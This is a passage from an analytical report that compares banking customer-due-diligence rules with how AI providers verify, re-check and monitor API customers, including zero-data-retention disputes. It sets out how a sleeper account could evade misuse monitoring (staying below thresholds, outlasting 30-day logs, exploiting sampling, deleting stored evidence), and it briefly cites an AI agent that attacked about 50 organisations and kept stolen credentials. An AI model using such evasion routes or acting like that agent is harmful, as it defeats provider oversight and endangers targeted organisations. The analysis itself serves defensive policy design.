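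AI providers can also sort customers into risk tiers, but treating older accounts as lower risk would be dangerous. FATF lists the length and regularity of the relationship among the factors that may raise or lower a customer's risk, and it allows banks to monitor low-risk customers less and update their details less often. If an AI provider relaxed its monitoring of older accounts in the same way, a sleeper account could escape scrutiny by building up a long history before misuse. FATF's interpretive note partly addresses this problem, because it does not treat a customer who is low-risk for identity checks as automatically low-risk for ongoing monitoring. An AI provider could make the same distinction by deciding how closely to monitor an account based on what the account can do. It would then monitor a five-year-old account approved for security research more closely than a new account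 with ordinary access.

Written triggers would make event-triggered reviews more consistent. FinCEN's examples translate fairly directly into a large unexplained change in volume, a new kind of activity, or a sign of new owners. A provider could add events that banks don't have, such as a request for zero data retention (ZDR) or for a trusted-access programme. FATF allows a version of step-up verification, in which a bank can postpone a low-risk customer's identity check until transactions pass a set amount. Anyone who learns fixed triggers can stay below them, so a provider would have reason to publish the general grounds for review but keep the exact thresholds private.

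FATF requires banks to keep customer files, including the results of any analysis, for at least five years after the relationship ends. An analyst who looks into a second alert can then see what the customer said about the first, and may find that two explanations that each sounded reasonable contradict each other. FATF also requires records detailed enough to reconstruct individual transactions. An AI provider cannot reconstruct the content of requests under zero data retention (ZDR), but it could still record what set off a review, what the customer answered and why the reviewer left the account open.

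Banking also has a rule for customers who serve other customers. With a "payable-through account", one bank lets another bank's customers use an account directly. FATF requires the first bank to satisfy itself that the second has checked those customers and can supply information about them on request. An API customer whose app serves its own users is in a similar position to the second bank, and safety identifiers do not tell the provider who those users are. A provider that followed the banking rule would also ask whether the API customer checks its users and could name one if necessary. This seems reasonable for a company that resells access to a model with strong hacking abilities, but it would be excessive for a recipe app.

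### What banks have that AI providers lack

Neither the US programme rules nor FATF's standards cover companies that sell access to AI models, so those companies lack both the duties and the legal protections that come with them. FinCEN's April proposal (2026) lists the eleven kinds of business that the US rules apply to, including banks, casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals. FATF extends many of the same duties to estate agents, lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents. Financial firms that neglect these duties face penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer.

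Banks send their reports to an authority that can combine them. Morrison Foerster describes a FinCEN analysis of 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and December 2025, that found about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to investment scams run from overseas. No single bank could have seen that pattern, and pooled reports would similarly help detect a customer who spreads misuse over several AI providers.

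AI providers have partial counterparts to this authority. US law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and shields them from most liability for doing so. This is close to the banking model but covers only one kind of crime. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. These include events such as a catastrophe or a loss of control over a model, but a suspicion that one customer is preparing a cyberattack does not appear to qualify. A provider can still report such a customer to the police, but it must decide for itself when a suspicion is strong enough to do so.

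Legal protection makes it easier for a bank to decide to report a customer. Under FATF's Recommendation 21, the law should protect a bank that reports in good faith from liability for breaking confidentiality, even if it did not know what the crime was or no crime took place. A bank can therefore report early, on limited evidence. An AI provider that reports a suspected cyberattack has to rely on its own contract terms and on general laws that allow disclosure in an emergency. Those laws suit an immediate threat to life better than the early, ambiguous signs that a trusted account is changing. A cautious provider may prefer to close the account and tell nobody, which leaves the customer free to start again with another provider.

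The tipping-off rule does not apply to AI providers either, and OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, include warnings before it suspends a user. Being open with customers is fairer to honest ones, who can explain themselves and correct mistakes, but it also alerts the operator of a sleeper account that someone is watching. A provider could adopt FATF's approach as its own policy by asking questions in most cases and investigating quietly where a question would give the suspect time to finish the misuse or destroy evidence. Unlike a bank, it could explain its full reasons once the investigation was over.

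Banks can also warn each other. The 2026 joint statement confirms that a US bank may share the facts behind a report with other banks, as long as it does not reveal the report itself. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act separately protects institutions that register with FinCEN to exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing.

Like banks, OpenAI and Anthropic must refuse customers whom the US government has sanctioned, because sanctions apply to American companies in general. But a sanctions list contains people the government has already identified, and the operator of a sleeper account would try not to be one of them. The industry's closest equivalent to banks' private warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats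 and worrying capabilities. Warnings about an attacker's methods could help another provider recognise the same behaviour. To stop a banned customer from moving to another provider, companies would also need to share names, with rules on who may see them and a way for wrongly listed customers to get off the list.

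## What AI providers verify, and when they verify again

No banking-style law governs how AI providers check their customers, so each company writes its own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed requirements for customers who want to sign up or gain more access, but they publish much less about how they re-check customers they have already approved.

### Checks at entry

OpenAI began verifying API organisations in April 2025. Verification required a government-issued ID and unlocked advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process, which has two parts. For the identity check, a person photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie. For the business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and activities, which OpenAI may compare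 with official registration or tax records. Some products need only one check. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already has.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder for one person to hold several verified accounts or to return after a ban, though a group could still verify one account per member.

Anthropic verifies customers through Persona, a company that checks identity documents. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical ID and sometimes a selfie, and also asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. It may ask for verification when customers try to use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". Anthropic does not say how often it runs these checks or how it chooses the accounts.

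Google and Microsoft sell both their own and other companies' models through their cloud services. For the most sensitive access, the company that built the model still vets the customer. A customer who uses Anthropic's Claude models through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry must link that cloud account to Anthropic and apply there for such access. The cloud company may then know how the customer pays and what else it runs, while Anthropic knows the customer's stated purpose for using the model. A re-check by either company could miss what the other knows.

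The cloud companies also have their own requirements. Google Cloud is phasing in two-step verification for all customers, which makes a stolen password less useful but does not establish who the customer is. As of 2025, Microsoft required customers of its Azure OpenAI service to apply before it would loosen content filters or switch off abuse monitoring.

### Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work

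OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that in April it added higher tiers for members willing to authenticate themselves further. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, and introduced its two current tiers in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a software fix works. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised attacks to find weaknesses in a company's own systems. The strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval on top of Red.

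A company that applies may have to describe its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the OpenAI organisation it will use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then runs a business check, and OpenAI itself assesses whether the company is suitable. A customer's payment record raises its usage limits, but buying more from OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

Approval takes effect only when an owner of the organisation has turned on Daybreak for a specific project other than the default one, and the customer's software uses Daybreak for the request. Someone who steals a key from one of the company's other projects therefore gets the ordinary refusals.

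OpenAI allows customers to use Daybreak only for their own internal security work. They may not resell it or build it into a product for outside users. Security firms that work for clients can join a separate partner scheme, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says access to the models stays with the partner. These rules would prevent most misuse by customers' end users if every customer followed them.

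Security requirements rise with the level of access. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which lets a company control all its staff logins in one place. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Individuals, who can normally get only Blue, need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy.

These measures protect well against account takeover but poorly against an approved customer whose aims change. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on other safeguards as well. OpenAI says that customers must also cover third parties' claims if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms, and that the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. This strongly deters an established company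 with money to lose, but does little to deter a shell company with none.

### What reopens a Daybreak approval

OpenAI publishes no expiry date or renewal schedule for Daybreak. Its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, does ask applicants to agree to provide further information both before and after they get access. Three kinds of event have led to new checks.

An individual can lose their approval if their account security lapses. Individuals who already had access needed a hardware key by 1 October 2026 to keep it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* had reported a deadline one month earlier. If someone later removes their last qualifying key or turns off the required protection, OpenAI can withdraw the approval. The person must then fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through another review, with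 no guarantee of getting access back. A security lapse is a good trigger for a re-check because software can detect it without reading anyone's prompts, and honest customers can easily understand it.

Stronger models can also require new approval. A customer with Blue approval gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but needs Red approval to get them on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore reviews the customer again before reducing refusals on some of its newer models, so customers gain less by building trust before misuse. Retiring old models has a similar effect. Only customers with existing approval can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. After that, these customers will need approval for another model.

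The third event was a technical fault in OpenAI's own verification process. After finding it, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply under the current requirements. OpenAI can therefore re-vet a group of existing customers at once. A faulty entry check can also go unnoticed until someone looks back at it, which is a reason to review customers periodically even if their behaviour has not changed.

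### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs a similar programme for security work. Until October 2026 it had one level of access, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now describes three.

| Tier | Permitted work | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defensive work, such as responding to attacks and analysing malware | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
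| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Stricter security, background checks on staff, evidence of a security programme or testing experience | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team access cannot meet | Up to 25 | None |

Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers, and Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. For Red Team access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must provide a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent document such as a redacted test report or client reference.

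This evidence is much harder to fake than a statement of purpose. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But a track record shows that someone can do security work, and a skilled attacker can do that too. The one-year rule excludes newly created companies but would not deter someone willing to wait.

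In its September 2026 email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic limited the approval to the uses the customer had described. It also mentioned "ongoing monitoring" and reserved the right to narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity fell outside those uses. Some requests, such as help developing ransomware, stay blocked even for approved customers.

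Anthropic publishes no expiry date or renewal schedule for this programme either. It says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so a review depends on someone first noticing a problem.

Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI to extend existing approvals to new models. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members did not have to apply again when the company moved them to the new tiers, which covered Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models. Members of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's strongest model, moved to the Specialized tier without needing reapproval for current models. This spares honest customers a second application, but it also means that a sleeper account can gain more valuable access without another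 entry check.

Customers can also change who uses the access. An administrator can add people up to the tier's limit without a new application. In the two higher tiers, these people must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements, but Anthropic relies on the customer to enforce this. A company could keep its approval even if most of the original team left and others replaced them. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces immediately lose the special access until the number of people falls back within the limit.

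Anthropic checks some security settings automatically, and a workspace that fails the check stays inactive. From 15 December 2026, Defense customers can no longer use API keys for this access and will need a login method that resists phishing (tricking someone into handing over their login details). Until then, their keys must expire within seven days. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but the approved customer can always make another.

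Customers who want to use the model to serve clients need separate approval for each service or product. In the simplest arrangement, the customer's own staff use Claude and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic therefore vets a customer again when it adds a service or product for clients, provided the customer reports the change.

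### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's biology programme puts more of the duty to report changes on the customer. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to show who it is, that the applicant may act for it, and that the research fits its mission. The organisation must tell OpenAI in writing if any of this information changes, and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Customers also confirm that they have internal controls, such as periodic access reviews and a named person responsible for insider threats.

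OpenAI may ask for more documents before it lets a customer continue, or suspend access, but it publishes no dates for doing either. The operator of a sleeper account would not report a change of purpose, but failing to report one is a serious breach of contract. This gives OpenAI clear grounds to end access if it discovers that a laboratory has closed or started a different kind of research.

Anthropic's equivalent is newer. In August 2026, its most capable generally available models still blocked professional biology questions, and *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. The programme seems to have no public help page like the cyber programme's, so outsiders cannot tell whether approvals expire or what would end them.

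### Identity checks for accounts already under suspicion

In June 2026, Anthropic changed its privacy policy, effective 8 July, to let it ask some existing users for a government ID and a selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the change applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The check lets these users appeal instead of losing their accounts outright.

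This is step-up verification of existing customers. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) says the policy applies to certain consumer uses, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats API customers. OpenAI also asks existing users for identification from time to time. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives compliance and security as the reasons and allows no exceptions.

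An identity check resolves some suspicions better than others. If Anthropic suspects that a user is under 18 or isn't the account holder, an ID and a selfie could settle the question. If it has flagged an account for asking how to attack a power station, an ID would show only who was asking. The check could still deter users who want to stay anonymous, and it would help the police if Anthropic later reported the user.

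A provider could make matters worse by assuming that a successful identity check settles the suspicion that prompted it. Someone running a sleeper account under their own name would pass easily, and the reviewer might then close the case. At Anthropic, passing a check does not protect an account from a later ban. The June version of its *Identity verification on Claude* listed repeated policy violations, an unsupported location and being under 18 among the reasons it might ban a verified account.

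### What a second identity check can show

A repeated identity check is most useful when control of an account has changed. Suppose the founder of a small security firm passes a check in March and sells the login in September. If the provider asks for a new selfie, the buyer's face will not match the founder's. The check could also expose someone who had borrowed the account, or reveal that one person was behind several seemingly unrelated customers.

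The provider needs a record from the first check to make this comparison. Persona holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. If Persona has already deleted the founder's photograph, a new selfie can show that the buyer matches the buyer's own ID, but it can't show that the buyer's face differs from the founder's. A change of name would still be a clue, though companies often have an innocent reason for it, such as a new administrator.

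A repeated business check can find that a company has closed, moved or changed its activities. It may reveal new owners if an official register records them, but many US companies no longer report their owners to the government. If the founder sells the whole firm and stays on as an employee, the founder will still pass an identity check, and the company's name and registration number will stay the same. To learn of the sale, the provider would have to ask about ownership or find the information in another source.

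Hardware keys similarly prove only that the person logging in has the right device. This is good protection against a thief in another country, but the holder can still give the device to someone else. A selfie taken during a risky request would be stronger evidence of who was there, but most API requests come from software running with no one present.

None of these checks can reveal what a correctly identified person intends to do. Even if the founder had planned from the start to use the firm's approval for an attack, the face, passport, company and hardware key would all still match in September.

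### Whether the law requires a second check

No US or EU law in force in December 2026 appears to require AI providers to re-check the identity of their API customers on a schedule. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer might choose to vet customers for that reason, but the Act does not set out customer checks like those in banking.

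In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules closer to those for banks. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their beneficial owners, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, a description that fits rented computing power much better than an API that returns a model's answers. The proposed rule was not binding, and the department had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the part on AI training.

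The interim rule on remote access to chips, by contrast, took effect in November 2026. Its licence requirement can apply to a data centre that switches to Chinese customers later, so the operator has reason to track its customers for as long as it uses the chips. But the rule concerns the supply of computing power and does not set up a general system for re-checking people who send requests to a model.

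The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on who Anthropic's existing customers were. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. The identity checks described above would have helped only partly, because a driving licence is acceptable identification but usually does not show nationality, and a business check does not establish each employee's nationality.

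The order ended on 30 June, when the Commerce Department wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Governments can therefore impose customer checks on particular models at short notice, even without a general law.

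Sanctions rules come closest to requiring providers to keep checking their customers. The US government adds names to its sanctions lists throughout the year, so a provider that checks customers only when they join may later break the law without noticing. The rules set no timetable for rechecking, but they give providers a strong reason to compare all their customers with each updated list.

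## What records a provider can use to compare past and present

A provider can only notice that a customer has changed if it has some record of the customer's earlier behaviour. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. What AI providers may retain became openly disputed in 2026.

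### What a provider can keep

Prompts and responses are the fullest record. A reviewer can use them to compare what a customer asked for in March with what it asked for in September. They are also the most sensitive record, because they may contain patients' notes, legal advice or unreleased code.

A classifier is software that scores each request for signs of forbidden use, such as writing malware. The provider can keep the score after deleting the text. If an account's scores rise, a reviewer knows that something may have changed, but without the text they cannot check whether the classifier was right.

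Request metadata includes when a request arrived, which key and model it used, how long it was, and any safety identifier the customer attached, but not the request's content. A provider can use it to spot a surge in volume or a move to new working hours, but not to tell whether a question about a software flaw came from someone fixing the flaw or someone exploiting it.

Billing and identity records show who pays and who passed the entry check. Companies usually keep billing records for years for tax reasons, so these may go back further than any other record. However, a sleeper account's billing details may never change. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics, billing information and other data without customer content. Its exemptions for sensitive customers apply to content, so system data is the record a provider is most likely to have for every account.

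### Log periods and exemptions

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some API features also need to store content. A saved conversation, for instance, stays until the customer deletes it, so the provider cannot count on having it as evidence against that customer.

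OpenAI offers two exemptions, both of which require its approval and keep customer content out of the abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets API features store that content, while zero data retention (ZDR) overrides any instruction to store a response. Customers can set these controls project by project, so OpenAI might have full logs for a company's help-desk chatbot and none for the company's research team. Neither exemption covers images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

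Customers can have an exemption for reasons unrelated to misuse. OpenAI requires approval for these controls before a customer can store data in most regions outside the United States, so a Canadian hospital that wants to keep its data in Canada will leave fewer records. In return, OpenAI requires exempt customers to ensure that their users follow its policies. That duty is reasonable for a hospital, but it offers no protection if the customer is the one misusing the model.

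Anthropic also grants zero data retention (ZDR) to some API customers, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. The record of a ZDR customer's past use therefore contains classifier scores but not the text that was scored.

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, that company may hold the records instead of the model's developer. When Anthropic requires data retention for its strongest models, Amazon keeps the data for customers using Amazon Bedrock, and Google keeps it for customers using Google Cloud. Amazon also sells a version called Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic holds the data itself. A customer who switches between these services splits its history between companies, and the company holding the newer records may not see the customer's earlier activity.

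### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which it now calls Covered Models, on 9 June 2026. They include Fable 5 and its successors, which any customer can buy, and the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and the models' responses for at least 30 days.

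Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An espionage or extortion campaign might consist of tasks that each look routine. Anthropic's employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

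Many customers accepted the security argument but could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a business that lets another firm hold its data must notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should review suspicious activity, but wanted their own staff to do it.

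Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it designed to look for patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). As an example of what it might find, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters someone who asks about the weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Both companies therefore agreed that checking one request at a time was no longer enough, but they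 disagreed about who should hold the stored text.

Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, even though it had called stored text essential in August.

Both systems are now in use. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic was opening EFS to eligible customers as a public beta. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that EFS is available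 to customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible customers can still, for a limited time, use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal business applications.

A customer of Fable 5.2 may have 30 days of text stored with Anthropic, text stored in its own cloud account, or no stored text, so a reviewer cannot tell from the model's name alone what evidence will be available.

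### Where the text goes and who can read it

When an insurance company uses OpenAI's API with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated checks still examine each request. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the insurer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the insurer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy. Convective takes these details from OpenAI's implementation guide.

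Automated systems then examine related records together. If they find a worrying pattern, the insurer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. If the insurer wants to appeal, it can share the text.

Customers can also manage their own encryption keys, in which case OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Software still has to read the text to check it, so the customer must allow decryption. In OpenAI's general key-management service, the customer holds the master key outside OpenAI's systems and gives OpenAI a role that is allowed to use the key to decrypt data. If Private Safety Processing works similarly, the customer's privacy depends on tight limits on what can use that role. The customer could also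 withdraw permission, which protects honest companies but could be used by a dishonest one to cut off an investigation.

Anthropic's design differs in how much text it stores. EFS customers store their own inputs and outputs, and automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, apparently without sampling. These systems check for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When they detect a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it and looks up the text in the customer's storage. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this monitoring and the data stays in its own environment.

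| Arrangement | Where the text is | Can the provider's staff read it? | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, up to 30 days | Yes | Text and classifier results |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, 30 days, only flagged or sampled exchanges | No | Category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic, default for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, at least 30 days | Approved reviewers only, for example after a flag | Patterns across requests, and flagged text |
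| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | Customer's storage | No | Results of checks on single requests, and possibly alerts about patterns |

The last entry is uncertain because Anthropic says that alerts go "directly to the customer" but doesn't say whether it receives a copy. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ordinary ZDR customers, and its checks on individual requests continue under EFS, so it should learn about any single request that looks clearly harmful. It may not learn about a pattern of requests that each look harmless, which is what EFS is meant to find. Where Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, Anthropic probably learns even less.

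Neither company has published a detection rate for its system. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent targeted roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case is good evidence that misuse can extend over many sessions, but it doesn't show that either design would have caught it.

### An honest company with a stolen key

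If a thief uses an API key stolen from the insurer to look for weaknesses in other companies' software, both designs work fairly well. The alert goes to the insurer's security team, who can quickly confirm that nobody at the company does that kind of work. They can cancel the key and read the thief's requests to find out what happened. They can do this better than a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic, who would not know whether the insurer had hired a security tester that month.

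Someone at the insurer has to read the alerts, though. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has a team for this, but at a smaller company, an alert on Friday evening might wait until Monday. OpenAI could act over the weekend because it receives a signal too. Anthropic could do so only if it gets the alert or if one of the thief's requests, taken alone, fails a check.

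Both designs also rely on the thief having only the API key. A thief who has also broken into the insurer's cloud account may be able to read the alerts or delete the stored text.

An employee who misuses the insurer's account is a similar case. The security team would want to stop that person and has the authority to, unless the employee belongs to the team or runs the company.

### A company that is itself the misuser

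Suppose a small security consultancy has built up a good record over nine months, and its founder, who also receives the alerts, begins to prepare an attack. From any alert, the founder learns that the monitoring has flagged something, and a full alert may show what. The founder can then stop, change their approach or finish quickly. They can also delete the stored text, although OpenAI should be able to tell from its index that a record is missing.

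OpenAI at least learns the type and severity of the consultancy's alert, but it has to decide what to do without seeing the text. A severe alert about cyberattacks from a security consultancy may reflect misuse or ordinary business. OpenAI could ask the founder for the relevant exchanges as a form of step-up verification, but the founder would choose which ones to hand over. A refusal might justify narrowing the account's access, though an honest firm bound by client confidentiality might also refuse.

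It is unclear whether Anthropic receives a copy of the alerts. If it does, it is in much the same position as OpenAI. Otherwise, the founder may be the only person who knows about the pattern. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse, but only if it finds out about the misuse.

Gogia's view of OpenAI's system applies to both here. He argues that zero data retention (ZDR) has moved the work of investigating to the customer rather than eliminating it. This is sensible when the customer is the victim, but it leaves the evidence in the suspect's hands when the customer is the suspect.

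Both companies reduce this risk by limiting who can have these arrangements. The customers who helped Anthropic design EFS included Visa, Mastercard and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Companies of that size are unlikely to be fronts for an attacker, although any of them could lose a key or employ a dishonest person. The risk would grow if providers offered the same terms to small firms based on a good payment record.

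### Safety Retention and the problem of advance notice

OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from a customer's ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring exemption, and then to keep that customer's content under different terms.

The milder version is called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, so the customer can't delete evidence, but nobody at OpenAI reviews the content unless the law requires it.

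Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content, even if it would otherwise have stayed private. OpenAI can use Safety Retention when reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". The rest of the customer's traffic stays under the earlier terms.

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before using either power. This is fair to an honest company and probably necessary, since the company may have promised its own clients that no outsider would read their data, and it needs time to warn them or switch to another model. The notice also does little harm in a case of theft, because it goes to the company, not the thief.

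However, the founder of the consultancy would learn from the notice that OpenAI was about to start reading flagged requests. They could then behave well until OpenAI lost interest, or move to another provider. Safety Retention also applies only to future requests, so it cannot recover what the founder sent before the notice. A bank, by contrast, already has the transaction records when it starts to investigate. Safety Retention is therefore mainly useful against a sleeper account for interrupting misuse.

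A provider could reduce the problem by including notice in the original contract. Every customer with ZDR would agree that certain alerts allow the provider to keep flagged content for a limited period, and the provider would tell the customer afterwards. Some regulated companies would probably reject those terms because they would have to accept that outsiders might read privileged material without warning.

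### Nine months of good behaviour and a 30-day log

Even a provider with full access to a 30-day log will soon lose the record of how an account used to behave. Suppose the consultancy behaves well for 270 days and starts its misuse on day 271. At the end of that day, the log holds 29 days of good behaviour and one day of misuse, so a sudden change should stand out. After ten days of misuse, the log still holds 20 good days, but after 30 it holds only misuse. If nobody has noticed by then, the misuse looks like the account's normal behaviour.

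A short log is therefore enough to catch a sudden change quickly, such as an account takeover, but it works poorly for slow changes. If the share of the consultancy's requests that concern attacking systems rises steadily from 2% to 20% over nine months, any 30-day log will show a rise of only about two percentage points, while a comparison with the first month would show a rise of 18 points.

The size of the gap depends on how long trust takes to earn. A 30-day log could cover the whole history of a customer who reaches Google's larger spending caps as soon as the rules allow. If an account needs many months to earn fewer refusals or ZDR, its history will be several times longer than the log. Providers could close the gap by granting trust sooner, but that would make a sleeper account easier to run.

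Sampling reduces the record further. If OpenAI's system stored a random 1% of exchanges (a rate invented for illustration), an account sending 10,000 requests a day would leave about 3,000 exchanges in storage at any time, enough to estimate what it normally does. But if the founder needed only five dangerous answers, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including even one. The provider would have to rely on the classifier to refer any that the sample missed. Any small sample is likely to miss such a small number of exchanges.

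Providers can keep suspicious content for longer. As of 2025, Anthropic's policy for business customers allowed it to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, instead of 30 days, and the related safety scores for up to seven years. OpenAI may also keep logs for longer to prevent harm. These records help a reviewer check whether an account has caused concern before. They are less useful for establishing what was normal, because the provider deletes the ordinary exchanges.

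Comparing an account with its behaviour nine months earlier therefore requires a summary that is kept after the text is deleted. Each month, software could record the account's volume, the share of its requests in a few broad subjects, the countries it was used from, its refusal rate and the spread of its classifier scores. Nine such summaries would fit on a page. They would show the consultancy's rise from 2% to 20% without preserving any of its text.

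OpenAI and Anthropic disclose some of the types of records that could be used for this comparison. OpenAI collects usage statistics and analytics as system data, and normally stores classifier results in its 30-day logs. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR). Neither company's announcement of its new system describes a long-term summary of each customer's normal use. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic does not give the length of its rolling window or argue that 30 days in particular is the right retention period.

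Customers who store their own data could keep it for longer. The Stack reports that EFS customers can set their own retention policies, so a bank could keep a year of text and let automated checks compare the first month with the last. But a company planning misuse would have good reason to choose the shortest period allowed.

### Privacy objections to longer records

A summary reveals less than a transcript, but it can still expose a customer's secrets. A sudden rise in a law firm's questions about data breaches might show that one of its clients has been hacked. The mix of topics a drug company asks about could show which disease it has started working on. Many API customers also compete with the company that sells them the model, and would not want it to hold a monthly profile of their business.

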